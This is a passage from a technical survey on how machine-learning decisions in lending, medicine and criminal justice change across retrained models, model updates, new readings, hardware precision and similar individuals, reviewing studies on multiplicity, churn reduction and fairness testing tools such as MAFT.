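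Miller and Blume then used data from real patients in GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The networks were again less stable than logistic regression. This time, though, the scores varied a good deal among high-risk patients, well above the treatment cut-off of about 7%, so much of the variation did not change the treatment decision. It would still matter to a doctor who uses the score itself, for example to judge how urgent a case is.

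An experiment that varies only seeds can miss much of the disagreement between models. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which half of the cases had random outcomes, so a set of good models should split evenly on them. They trained 10,000 decision trees on one fixed sample, varying seeds and settings, and the trees disagreed far less than they should have. When they trained 200 trees on bootstrap samples, they found most of the expected disagreement. The number of models mattered much less than resampling the data. On COMPAS, 500 retrained trees disagreed on 48% of people, while a complete enumeration of over two million simple trees gave 52%.

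The outcomes in the training records also depend partly on luck. George, Needell and Ustun (2025) point out in *Observational Multiplicity* that a past borrower with an 80% chance of repaying either repaid or didn't, and the lender's data hold only that one result. If a few borrowers had been luckier, the same procedure would have produced a different model and perhaps a different answer for Ben. To estimate the effect, George and colleagues treat a fitted model's probabilities as true, draw new outcomes from them, and retrain. The estimate can mislead if those probabilities are wrong. For example, a model that wrongly puts every probability at 0 or 1 would look perfectly stable, because every redraw would give the same outcomes.

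Even routine data cleaning affects multiplicity. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026), in *Data as a Lever*, studied an income-prediction dataset with missing values and found that multiplicity ranged from 14% to 24% depending on how they filled the gaps.

### How much disagreement there is

Lockfisch and colleagues varied much less than any of this. Their models differed only in the starting weights of the last layer, and the rest of each network started with weights learned from everyday photographs. Even so, the 50 models in one ultrasound group disagreed on half of the images, compared with about 1% in one blood cell group.

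Differences between the tasks explain much of that range. The blood cell collection had 11,959 training images, and the models were right about 99% of the time. The ultrasound collection had only 546 training images and 156 test images, and accuracy averaged between 84% and 89% depending on the network. Counting every image on which even one model's prediction differs also widens the absolute gap. Two randomly chosen ultrasound models disagree on 10.6% of images, compared with 0.4% for two blood cell models.

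The models may also have differed in quality. Besides comparing overall accuracy, Lockfisch and colleagues ran McNemar's test, which compares two models case by case and is much more sensitive. For one type of network on abdominal scans, the test detected a difference between the best of the 50 models and 88% of the others, although choosing the best model after seeing the results exaggerates such differences. Part of the disagreement on those scans may therefore be between better and worse models. A hospital would still have had difficulty picking the better ones, because a model's rank on the validation images was a poor guide to its rank on the test images.

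*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a study of prisoners by Singh and Castillo, reached a less alarming conclusion. It concerns RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to support decisions on parole and sentence conditions. Singh and Castillo collected records of 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019 and noted who returned to prison for a crime committed within five years. They then searched for alternative scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for facts such as a history of violence or a lack of family support. The search started from ten different seeds and produced 78 systems whose error on the training data was close to that of the best one found, and whose gaps in error rates between groups were similarly small.

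Two of these systems picked at random agreed on 91% of predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of them. The systems weighted the facts very differently, but those differences mostly changed predictions for people close to the cut-off.

Singh and Castillo compare the 91% with the lowest agreement that is mathematically possible. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs disagree about that person. Total disagreement is therefore greatest when the models spread their errors as evenly as possible over everybody. Let μ be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ the part of μ after the decimal point. Then

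average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / (K(K − 1)/2)

With ten models that are each wrong about 10% of people, μ is 1 and the minimum agreement is 1 − 9/45, or 80%. Agreement is that low only if exactly one model is wrong about each person. If all ten are wrong about the same people, agreement is 100%. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the test error of the study's ordinary scoring systems, the minimum would be about 54%. The observed agreement was much higher, at 91%, because the systems mostly made the same mistakes.

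The same measure brings the studies closer together than their conclusions suggest.

| Study | Cases | What varied | Any disagreement | Chance that two models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | COMPAS | Worst-case search | 44% | Not measured |
| Cooper and colleagues | COMPAS, random forests | Training data | Not given | At least about 15% |
| Lockfisch and colleagues | Blood cells, one network | Seed for last layer | 1.2% | 0.4% |
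| Lockfisch and colleagues | Breast ultrasounds, one network | Seed for last layer | 50% | 10.6% |
| Singh and Castillo | Released prisoners | Seed and search | About 30% | 9% |

(The figure for Cooper and colleagues is derived from their report that about half of the cases had a self-consistency below 0.7.) On the measure in the last column, the reassuring prison study is close to the most alarming part of the medical one. Singh and Castillo call disagreement limited because they compare it with a very low theoretical minimum, while Lockfisch and colleagues call it a serious risk because they consider the patients on whom the models disagree.

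The studies also differ in substance. Singh and Castillo trained all 78 systems on the same records, so their result excludes the effect of resampling, which was the larger one in Miller and Blume's simulation. They also required that adverse facts never lower a person's risk score, and kept only systems with small gaps between groups. They suggest that these requirements may rule out many of the models that would have disagreed. Marx and colleagues set no such requirements and searched for any model that could reverse a prediction, which Singh and Castillo did not attempt.

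The amount of conflict found also depends on which models count as "equally good". In their data-variation experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, which was about 78% accurate. A model with 68% accuracy is hardly equally good, and some of the conflict they found must come from such models. Their comparison between ways of varying the data still holds, because they used the same limit throughout.

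### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to train many models and take a majority vote of their predictions. If each new model has a 70% chance of approving Ana, a vote of 101 models will approve her practically every time. But Ben's chance is 50%, and voting leaves it there, as Cooper and colleagues note about evenly split cases. Bootstrap samples come from a single dataset, so a vote among models trained on them can't correct for chance features of that dataset. A vote is also harder to explain to an applicant than a single scoring system, so Singh and Castillo did not want to rely on voting for prisoners.

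Cooper and colleagues therefore abstain from a prediction when self-consistency falls below a chosen level. They use 0.75, which means that at least 87 of 101 models must agree. On the older census data, single random forests were wrong 17% of the time on average, while the abstaining version was wrong on 8% of the cases it did predict. The error rate on the cases it declined was close to 40%, so most of the predictions the lender would give up by abstaining had little value.

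But somebody has to decide the remaining cases, and there can be many. On COMPAS, the same threshold would have sent almost half the people to another decision process. On the census data, it abstained more often on men than on women. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that a lender who abstained on every contested case would have an abstention rate equal to ambiguity, which is 44% for the COMPAS models of Marx and colleagues. Cooper and colleagues also tried a vote among groups of models that had already voted internally. It abstained less, but its error on the census data rose to 14%. Human reviewers may be inconsistent too, and none of these experiments tests whether they would treat Ben less arbitrarily.

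Lockfisch and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which a group of models gives a diagnosis only if every model agrees. They found that five models were enough to reduce arbitrary predictions substantially on most of their datasets, which takes much less computation than using 200.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems produces, based on the legal principle that doubt should be resolved in favour of the accused. This rule wrongly labelled 28% of non-reoffenders as high-risk, compared with 43% under their ordinary scoring systems, but it missed 31% of reoffenders, up from 17%. (RisCanvi currently misses 84%.) Overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 71%.

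They give two reasons for that gain. Most released prisoners don't reoffend, so the doubtful cases usually turn out to be low-risk. The training data also lacked recent releases who had stayed out of prison, because five years had not yet passed. A lender whose doubtful applicants mostly default would lose money under the same rule. Under this policy, adding a system to the pool can lower a person's score but never raise it, so the size of the pool becomes another arbitrary choice.

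Choosing a simpler model takes fewer resources than any of these methods. Miller and Blume recommend treating stability as a main criterion when models have similar accuracy, and their logistic regression did well on it. But if the truth is more complicated than a simple model allows, the model will be consistently wrong about some people. Lockfisch and colleagues found cases where a larger model was more stable. Moving from a network with 5.3 million adjustable numbers to one with 19.5 million raised accuracy on the ultrasounds from 85% to 89%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 13 percentage points. On three other datasets, the larger network didn't change accuracy or overall stability much, though it did change which images were unstable. The two studies are compatible if extra flexibility improves stability when it raises accuracy and otherwise only gives models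 more ways to disagree.

A lender could also fix the seed, or use a training method with no randomness. Ana would then get the same answer however often the lender retrained on the same records. George and colleagues ask whether this resolves multiplicity or merely hides it. Mostly it hides it, because the model still depends on chance in how the data were collected.

More data reduces the instability that comes from sampling, as the fall from 49 to 15 points in Miller and Blume's table shows. Collecting it is slow and expensive, and for rare diseases it may be impossible. George and colleagues suggest collecting new labels where predictions are least certain, which should make each additional record more useful. However, lower measured multiplicity isn't always an improvement. Ganesh and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that making one training record harder to classify can shrink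 the set of models that meet a fixed standard for a good model, which leaves fewer models to disagree even though the data are worse.

### Does an arbitrary prediction wrong anyone?

All these remedies have drawbacks, and whether a lender owes them to Ben depends on whether he has a valid complaint. Marx and colleagues think he does, because people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. Cooper and colleagues argue that decisions this close to random undermine the legitimacy of automated decision-making. The lender would also have trouble explaining the rejection to Ben. It could say that his debts are too high, but five equally good models would have approved him with the same debts.

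Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), disagree that arbitrariness is wrong in itself. As Lockfisch and colleagues summarise the argument, an isolated arbitrary decision is not inherently a moral problem unless some other right entitles the person to a non-arbitrary one. Creel and Hellman see a more serious harm when many employers use the same system, because all of them may then reject the same person arbitrarily.

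Suppose ten employers each use their own model, and each model has an independent 30% chance of rejecting a qualified applicant for no good reason. On average the applicant loses three of the ten jobs, but the chance of losing all ten is about six in a million. If the employers share one model, the applicant still loses three jobs on average, but the chance of losing all ten rises to 30%. Sharing a model makes no single decision more arbitrary, but it leaves an applicant who needs only one job far worse off.

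This seems right for hiring but is less convincing where people can't go elsewhere. A prisoner in Catalonia faces one prison service, so a single arbitrary score already has the reach that Creel and Hellman worry about. In medicine, Lockfisch and colleagues invoke the argument's own exception. They hold that patients have rights to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based treatment, and that a diagnosis that depends on a random seed is hard to reconcile with either.

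According to Ganesh and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and Lee (2025) divide the cases in a similar way. They favour diversity among models when the question is a matter of values or many organisations decide, and consistency, even if it rests on an arbitrary choice, when the question is factual or only one organisation decides. Many real decisions fit both descriptions. Whether an applicant will repay a loan, for instance, is a factual question, but many lenders answer it.

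The problem Creel and Hellman worry about is harder to avoid than the arithmetic suggests, because the arithmetic assumed that the ten models make independent mistakes. In the experiments, Singh and Castillo's 78 systems mostly made the same mistakes, even though they weighted the facts very differently. Ten employers who train separate models on similar records could therefore reject many of the same people without buying the same product. This overlap makes a prediction less arbitrary for one employer, but it also leaves a wrongly rejected applicant with fewer employers to try.

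## Observation over time: updates, new readings and new hardware

Retraining experiments compare models that a lender might have built. Ana deals only with the model in use, so she cares whether her result changes when the lender replaces that model, receives new information about her, or moves the same model to another machine.

### Counting the changes at an update

Churn is the share of people whose decision changes when one model version replaces another. To measure it, a lender can use both versions to score 1,000 past applicants whose outcomes it knows.

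| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 60 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, and 70 decisions change, so churn is 7%. Of those changes, 40 are corrections. The other 30 are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, which Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, call negative flips. They also count benign flips, from one wrong answer to another, but these need at least three possible answers. With yes-or-no decisions, every change is either a correction or a negative flip, so two figures are enough to work out the negative flips:

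negative flips = (churn − gain in accuracy) / 2

Here, (7% − 1%) / 2, or 3%, of people lose a correct decision. In the worst case that Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe for the same one-point gain in overall accuracy, churn is 19% and 9% of people lose a correct decision.

The word "correction" makes the new model sound slightly better than it is. If two equally accurate models disagree about 6% of people, switching from either one to the other produces 3% corrections and 3% negative flips. Of the 40 corrections in the table, only the ten in excess of the negative flips are evidence of improvement. A lender can fill in such a table only for people who received a loan, because it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

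### Keeping a new model close to the old one

The usual way to reduce churn is distillation, which trains the new model partly on the old model's scores. For each past borrower, the new model aims at a blend:

target = λ × outcome + (1 − λ) × old score

The outcome is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise, and the developer chooses λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, a borrower with an old score of 0.81 gets a target of 0.905 if they repaid and 0.405 if they defaulted. Because each target includes the old score, a few lucky or unlucky borrowers have less influence on the new model.

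Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, explain why this works. They look for the most accurate model whose scores stay, on average, within a set distance of the old ones. In the ideal case, where the true probabilities are known, the best such model is itself a blend:

new score = λ × true probability + (1 − λ) × old score

Training on blended targets gives the same answer, so a developer can limit churn by adjusting λ instead of solving a harder optimisation problem. The proof's limit applies to scores, so people close to the cut-off can still get a different decision.

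The second formula also shows that the harder a developer pulls the new model towards the old one, the more of the old mistakes the new model keeps. Adam and colleagues call this a trade-off between stability and plasticity. Suppose an applicant's old score is 0.70, the true probability of repaying is 0.86 and the cut-off is 0.80. With λ at 0.5, the new score is 0.78 and the lender wrongly rejects the applicant again. With λ at 0.75, the score is 0.82 and the applicant gets the loan.

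Jiang and colleagues found that some churn can be removed without this loss in overall accuracy. They trained a neural network on 1,000 records and its successor on those plus 1,000 more, and repeated this 100 times. They looked for the lowest churn each method could reach while staying at least as accurate as ordinary retraining. Distillation cut churn from 6.3% to 4.4% on census records used to predict income, and from 10.0% to 5.6% on a bank dataset. With this network, it beat every other method on all 12 tabular datasets. However, they chose λ by its results on the test data, so a lender that has to choose it in advance may gain less. Across the other network sizes, distillation's lead shrank when the old model had only 100 training records, probably because the new model learns less from an inaccurate one.

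Adam and colleagues keep the old model running beside the new one. One version of their method uses the new model's prediction only if that model is more confident than the old one, both at the end of training and on average during it. On the census data, this version reduced negative flips to 0.7%, compared with 2.8% under ordinary retraining and 1.3% with distillation. It doubles the computation needed for each decision because both models have to run.

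Accuracy stayed at about 85% throughout, so the method prevented about as many corrections as negative flips. If negative flips fall by two percentage points, the method spares about two in every 100 people from losing a correct decision and leaves about two others with a wrong one that ordinary retraining would have corrected. That may be a fair trade-off for doctors who have learned when to trust a model, but it is harder to justify to an applicant whom the old model wrongly rejected.

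Adam and colleagues also assume that old and new records come from the same population, so that all churn is due to the update. In lending, an update often follows a change in the economy. A new model that stays close to the old one may then preserve outdated scores.

### Predicting whose decision will change

Before updating a model, a lender can identify many of the people whose predictions are at risk of changing. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained neural networks on three sets of records and flagged everyone on whom equally good models disagreed. To simulate a small update, they trained the old model on a random 95% of the records and the new one on all of them. For a large update, they trained the old model on only half.

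| Records | Flagged beforehand | Changed in small update | Share of these flagged | Changed in large update | Share of these flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 4.7% | 2.8% | 73% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 2.9% | 85% | 5.0% | 47% |
| Mortgages | 2.1% | 0.7% | 78% | 4.2% | 68% |

A randomly chosen 5% of people would contain about 5% of the changes, so the flags are very informative. They work less well for large updates, where up to half of the changes affected unflagged people. Many flagged people also keep the same decision. In the small census update, decisions changed for 2.8% of people, and 73% of those people had been flagged. That is about 2% of everyone, so fewer than half of the flagged people received a different decision.

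These percentages are approximate. In the large mortgage update, 68% of 4.2% is 2.9% of applicants, which is more than the 2.1% flagged in total, so the averages can't all describe the same runs. A second type of network, designed to estimate its own uncertainty, caught between 81% and 91% of changes in small updates, but it flagged 10% to 14% of people.

When a lender tells Ben that clearing $500 of debt would qualify him, it could check whether his improved application would be flagged. If so, it could promise to honour the advice for a few months or warn him that the answer may change.

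### Updates that add information about some people

Some updates give a model a new kind of data that may be available for only some people. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated such an update with 78,475 visits to an emergency department. Three hours into each visit, their original model used arrival details and monitored vital signs to predict whether the hospital would admit the patient. The update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then. For comparison, they also retrained the model on the original inputs alone.

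Each model put the 20% of patients with the highest scores on an alert list. With the update, the list included 38.4% of all patients who were later admitted, compared with 35.9% with plain retraining. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, for whom the update contained no new measurements, the share fell from 18.8% with plain retraining to 4.2% with the update. At a second hospital, it fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

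It is debatable whether the untested patients dropped down the list for a relevant reason. Doctors tend to order tests for patients who worry them, so a missing test is evidence of lower risk. Hospital staff admitted 22.7% of the untested patients. The retrained model had predicted 33.9% on average, and the updated model predicted 26.7%, which is closer. But the updated model was no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones within the untested group. A seriously ill patient who has not been tested drops down the list because untested patients are usually less ill. This is a serious weakness because the list is meant to show doctors whom to look at next.

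Methods that protect consistency helped only a little. In one variant, Siddappa and colleagues froze the original model and added a separate term for the laboratory data. The untested patients stayed in the same order, but the list included only 7.3% of the untested patients who were later admitted, because tested patients overtook them. Similarly, if a lender has a fixed number of loans to give, an applicant whose score never changes can lose a loan to applicants whose scores rise.

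Reserving places on the list worked much better. When untested patients kept the share of alerts they had under plain retraining, the list caught 18.7% of the untested patients who were admitted and still caught 38.1% of all admitted patients. However, it caught only 11.7% of the untested Black patients who were admitted, compared with 14.2% under plain retraining.

### New readings from one patient

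A hospital may update a model a few times a year, but a monitoring system can rescore a patient every few minutes. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, introduced CAREBench, a set of tests that measures how steady such scores are as well as how accurate. For every pair of times no more than ten minutes apart, they divide the change in a patient's score by the time between them, and then average:

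instability = average of |score at t − score at t′| / |t − t′|

Suppose a model scores a patient three times at five-minute intervals and gives 0.30, 0.32 and 0.31. The three pairs of scores differ by 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001 per minute, an average of 0.0023. If the scores are instead 0.30, 0.60 and 0.30, the average is 0.04, about 17 times as high.

The ratio is the one in the Lipschitz condition for individual fairness, with time in place of the distance between two people. The Lipschitz condition limits the largest ratio, but CAREBench reports the average, so one large jump in a few otherwise stable hours has little effect on the result. Keoliya and colleagues also count how often a score crosses the alert level of 0.5, which detects some of these jumps.

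The study compared six models on stored hospital records. Two were conventional tree-based models that used summary statistics, and three were small neural networks that read the sequence of measurements. The sixth was Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model from 2025, which estimated risk without being trained on the task. The table gives accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a patient who goes on to have the event gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't (0.5 is equivalent to guessing).

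| Event | Time ahead | AUROC, Qwen3 | AUROC, best other | Instability, Qwen3 | Instability, worst other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerously high potassium | 1 hour | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Dangerously low blood sugar | 1 hour | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Deteriorating vital signs | 1.5 hours | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Sepsis | 1.5 hours | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 6 hours | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
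| Death in hospital | 12 hours | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Qwen3 was the least stable model on every task but also the most accurate at predicting death. The size of the gap is uncertain because Keoliya and colleagues report two sets of figures for three tasks. In their main tables, Qwen3's instability is 10.67 for potassium, 11.68 for blood sugar and 1.37 for intensive care, much higher than the values above, which come from their full results. The 1.37 matches the number of alert changes listed for the same task, so it is probably a copying error.

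The results for alert changes are more mixed. For deteriorating vital signs, Qwen3's predictions crossed the alert level five times per patient on average, while those of the tree-based models crossed it less than once. For intensive care, Qwen3's predictions crossed it 1.4 times, slightly less often than those of two of the neural networks. Keoliya and colleagues ran Qwen3 with random sampling, so it could have given different answers to an unchanged record. Some of its instability may therefore have come from sampling rather than new readings.

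The most stable model on most tasks was a neural network that first predicted the patient's next measurements and then calculated the risk from them. For high potassium, its predicted risk crossed the alert level 0.3 times per patient, compared with 1.7 for a similar network without that step. But it was less accurate on several tasks, and it was the least stable of the five trained models when predicting deteriorating vital signs.

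Low instability isn't always desirable. If a blood test shows potassium just below the level that counts as an emergency, the risk score should jump. A model whose score stayed steady would do better on CAREBench's measure but put the patient in danger. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't account for real changes in a patient's condition. They also found that measured instability tends to be higher where hospitals take readings more often.

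One way to judge a jump in a patient's score is to remove the newest reading and score the patient again for the same moment. If the score falls back, the reading caused the jump, and a doctor can say whether such a reading justifies it. If the score stays high, something else caused the jump, perhaps random sampling or the passage of time. The passage of time can also justify a change in score, since a patient still being well four hours after arrival is some evidence against serious illness. Keoliya and colleagues already add and remove the latest measurements to produce their scores, so a future benchmark could report this comparison.

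The test would also expose changes that are harder to defend. Siddappa and colleagues' main model has an input that records whether laboratory results exist. When a patient's first result arrives, this input shifts the score by a fixed amount, whatever the result is. A normal result could therefore raise the patient's risk score. The suspicion that led the doctor to order the laboratory test may well have been relevant evidence, but it existed before the result arrived.

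### The same model on another machine

Moving a model to different hardware adds no evidence about anyone, so any decision that changes as a result changes needlessly. Zhang and Chu, whose mortgage results appear in the lender example, tested for such changes across 204,204 decisions. They used a language model with 4 billion adjustable numbers (a 4B model) to predict income and employment from census records, assess mortgage applications, and predict the risk of readmission from hospital stays. They kept the weights, records and cut-offs fixed and used 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, as the reference.

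Strict 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the decisions on any of three graphics processors. The table shows the results for a faster format called TF32 on two of them, the H100 and the RTX 4090, and for two compressed formats that companies use to run models cheaply.

| Task | Decisions | TF32, H100 | TF32, RTX 4090 | 16-bit (BF16) | 8-bit (FP8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 39,133 | 9 | 8 | 176 | 976 |
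| Employment | 75,763 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 67 |
| Mortgages | 69,370 | 23 | 21 | 264 | 1,789 |
| Readmission | 19,938 | 7 | 7 | 134 | 822 |
| All | 204,204 | 41 | 39 | 586 | 3,654 |

TF32 rounds the numbers that enter each multiplication to about three significant digits. This changed roughly one decision in 5,000 (41 on the H100 and 39 on the RTX 4090), often for different people on the two processors. Zhang and Chu report an overlap of 0.38, meaning that 38% of the people whose decision changed on either processor had it change on both. That is 22 people on both, 19 on the H100 only and 17 on the RTX 4090 only. For the 36 people whose decision changed on only one processor, the result depended on which processor the operator used. The same decisions changed when the runs were repeated, so running the model again on the same processor would not have revealed this.

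As the lender example showed, rounding can change a decision only if the error δ is at least as large as the gap between the cut-off t and the score s under the reference arithmetic, or |s − t| ≤ |δ|. With a cut-off of 0.8000 and an error of −0.0002, a score of 0.8001 becomes 0.7999 and the person loses the loan, while a score of 0.8100 becomes 0.8098 and the decision stays the same.

The measurements fit this rule. TF32 changed only five of a conventional neural network's decisions across the four tasks, and all five had scores within 0.00021 of the cut-off. It changed no decisions for logistic regression or for models built from decision trees. Many hospital risk tools add up whole-number points, and their results don't change even in the 16-bit format, because computers add small whole numbers exactly.

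Errors can also fall mostly in one direction. The default setting of one Apple software library drops extra digits instead of rounding. On the employment task, it changed 31 of the neural network's decisions, all in the same direction. Of the 31 people affected, 27 were men, although men made up only 54% of the people just below the cut-off. Because there are so few cases, Zhang and Chu treat this as an illustration of the mechanism and not as evidence of discrimination.

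The compressed formats need separate treatment because they change more than the arithmetic. TF32 leaves the stored weights untouched and affects only the arithmetic. An 8-bit format also rounds the weights, and switching to it usually means running the model with different software. The 3,654 changed decisions therefore reflect the combined effect of these changes, and the figures don't show how many are due to arithmetic. The 8-bit format also produced much larger errors. On the model's logit scale, TF32 changed no decision more than 0.08 from the cut-off, while the 8-bit format changed some that were more than 8 away.

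Compression can shift everyone's scores at once. Zhang and Chu also tested a 24B language model, whose 8-bit version selected 54% of people on the employment task, up from 45% under strict 32-bit arithmetic. The gap between the selection rates of men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the five-point limit they had set for their audit. Most of this apparent gain in fairness came from selecting more people. When they made both versions select the same number, the gap was 5.4 points and the audit failed again.

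TF32 changed 0.02% of decisions, far fewer than the 0.7% to 5.8% that changed when Watson-Daniels and colleagues updated ordinary networks. The 8-bit version changed 1.8%, about as many as a small data update. A lender that compresses its model should therefore treat the result as a new version and measure its churn. The comparison with ordinary updates is rough, because the 4B model was close to guessing on readmission and selected almost nobody on employment, and because the number of changes depends on how many scores lie near the cut-off.

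Strict 32-bit arithmetic avoids the problem, but on the H100 it took about four times as long as TF32 and cost $42 per million decisions instead of $10. The difference is trivial for a lender that makes a million decisions a year, but it would be substantial for an advertising system that makes millions of predictions a second.

### The population stability index

Lenders have monitored credit models for a long time, and a common tool is the population stability index. It sorts people into bands by score and compares the share in each band now with the share when the model was launched:

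index = sum over all bands of (share now − share at launch) × ln(share now / share at launch)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With three bands and a cut-off of 0.80, the calculation might look like this.

| Score band | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.80 and above | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |

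The index is 0.063. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026), which is about customers leaving a phone company rather than churn between models, recommends retraining when the index exceeds 0.20. By that rule, the lender doesn't need to retrain its model, even though it now approves 40% of applicants instead of 50%.

The index also doesn't measure how individual predictions change. Suppose a new model moves 100 of 1,000 applicants from the top band to the middle one and a different 100 from the middle to the top. Every band keeps its share, so the index is zero, but 200 people have a different decision and churn is 20%. Conversely, if an advertising campaign brings in many applicants with low incomes, the index rises even though the model would still give every earlier applicant the same score.

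The telecommunications paper applies the index to the model's inputs, such as monthly charges, instead of its scores. Used this way, the index can't detect a change of model, because replacing the model doesn't change the inputs. A high value triggers retraining, which can itself change individual decisions. The index is useful for measuring the stability of a population, but a lender can't use a low value to show that Ana would get the same answer as last year.

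### What companies publish about systems in use

All of these experiments used stored records. Siddappa and colleagues simulated their updates, and Zhang and Chu did not observe any real lending or hospital decisions. There is much less public evidence about models in daily use.

Meta published one of the fuller accounts of monitoring models over time in a 2024 engineering post about the models that choose advertisements on its platforms. Its engineers refresh these models constantly. A system called Snapshot Validator tests each new version on held-out data before it goes live, and Meta credits it with a 74% fall in corrupted versions over two years. Other tools watch for sudden changes in the inputs, the training labels and the overall accuracy of the predicted probabilities. Meta calls this work "prediction robustness" and "stability", using "stability" to mean that the quality of predictions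 stays consistent. Meta gives no figure in the post for how often a refresh changes the prediction for a particular person.

Some companies could produce such a figure easily. Jiang and colleagues, who work at Google, describe live tests in which people often have to judge the cases where a candidate model and the current one disagree, so anyone who runs such a test already has a list of the disagreements. Adam and colleagues mention that Tesla runs old and new versions side by side to compare their predictions. Before each update, a lender could similarly score the last quarter's applicants with both versions and publish how many would lose a loan and how many would gain one.

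## Search and proof: finding similar people who are treated differently, or ruling them out

To test stability across people, testers compare one model's decisions for two similar people, whereas tests of retraining and updates compare several models' decisions for one person. Real records seldom contain two people who match in everything except sex, so testers usually make the second one up. They copy Ana's application, change only the entry for sex, and run both versions through the model. If the decisions differ, the two versions are a discriminatory pair.

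*MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a search tool of the same name, also counts pairs that differ in several protected attributes at once. The test checks individual fairness with a very simple similarity metric, in which the distance between two records that differ only in protected attributes is zero. This avoids most of the argument over who counts as similar, but the test never compares Ana with Ben, who earns $200 less.

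The test is also easy to pass. A lender can rule out discriminatory pairs by sex just by deleting the entry for sex from its data. But Castiglione and colleagues point out that other features can act as surrogates for the missing one, so passing shows only that the model doesn't use the entry itself.

The simplest way to run the test is on records drawn at random. If 10,000 random draws produce no discriminatory pair, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of such records would produce one. Random draws show how common discriminatory pairs are, but they easily miss rare ones. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, ran a random test of roughly this size on 25 networks. For four networks that predict whether a bank's customers will open a deposit account, changing the customer's age never changed the prediction in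 the random test, but a directed search found a discriminatory pair for each network.

### A search in two phases

Aequitas, a tool from 2018, introduced a two-phase search. The global phase looks for discriminatory pairs across the whole input space, and the local phase looks for more around each one found. Aequitas chose its moves at random, giving more weight to those that had worked before. ADF (2020) replaced most of this random choice with gradients. A gradient gives, for each attribute, the rate at which the model's output changes when that attribute rises slightly.

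ADF took this idea from adversarial attacks. In a well-known attack, the fast gradient sign method, the attacker changes every attribute by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the model's error:

altered input = x + ε × sign(slope of the error at x)

An attacker tries to push one input across the decision boundary, while a fairness tester pushes two similar inputs towards it together, hoping that one crosses before the other and they get different predictions.

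MAFT keeps the two phases, and its global phase works like this:

1. Sort the real records into four clusters and take starting records from each in turn, so that the search covers different kinds of people.
2. Create every version of the record that differs only in protected attributes. If any version gets a different decision, save the record and go to the next starting point.
3. Otherwise, pick the version whose score differs most from the original's and compute the slopes for both.
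4. Wherever the two slopes have the same sign, move that attribute one step in the direction that makes the model less confident of its decision. Return to step 2, up to ten times.

Suppose the lender's income model from the theory section gave men a small bonus, so that the logit is 0.04 × income − 1.6 for women and 0.04 × income − 1.5 for men. A woman who earns $45,000 gets the loan, and so does an otherwise identical man. Both slopes are positive, so the search lowers both incomes by $1,000 at a time. After six steps, at $39,000, the woman's logit is −0.04 and the man's is 0.06, so the search has found a pair in which the lender would reject the woman and approve the man.

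The local phase starts from that pair and makes small changes to one attribute at a time, usually one that barely affects the score. These changes will probably leave both decisions as they were, so each new version is probably another discriminatory pair.

ADF needs access to the network's weights to compute its slopes. MAFT estimates each slope by raising the attribute by a small amount h and scoring the record again:

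slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h

An outside auditor can estimate the slope from the scores alone by changing an input by a small step h and dividing the change in score by h. For f(x) = x² at x = 2, an h of 0.001 gives an estimate of 4.001, close to the true slope of 4. For coded application data, Wang and colleagues recommend an h of 1, the smallest step an attribute can take, because much smaller values gave useless estimates.

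Across 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, MAFT generated about 15 times as many discriminatory records as Aequitas, though 28% fewer per second. It generated 8% more than ADF, but that difference was not statistically significant. Estimated slopes therefore seem to work about as well as exact ones. This matters for auditors because computing exact slopes requires a model's weights, which companies rarely share.

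### What the counts mean

If a tool reports 50,000 discriminatory pairs, they may all come from one defect. The biased income model has a single fault, the bonus for men. If the form also has ten boxes that hardly affect the score, the local phase can vary them to produce thousands of pairs from that fault. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 starting records and 1,000 local attempts around each success, so their limits permit nearly a million pairs.

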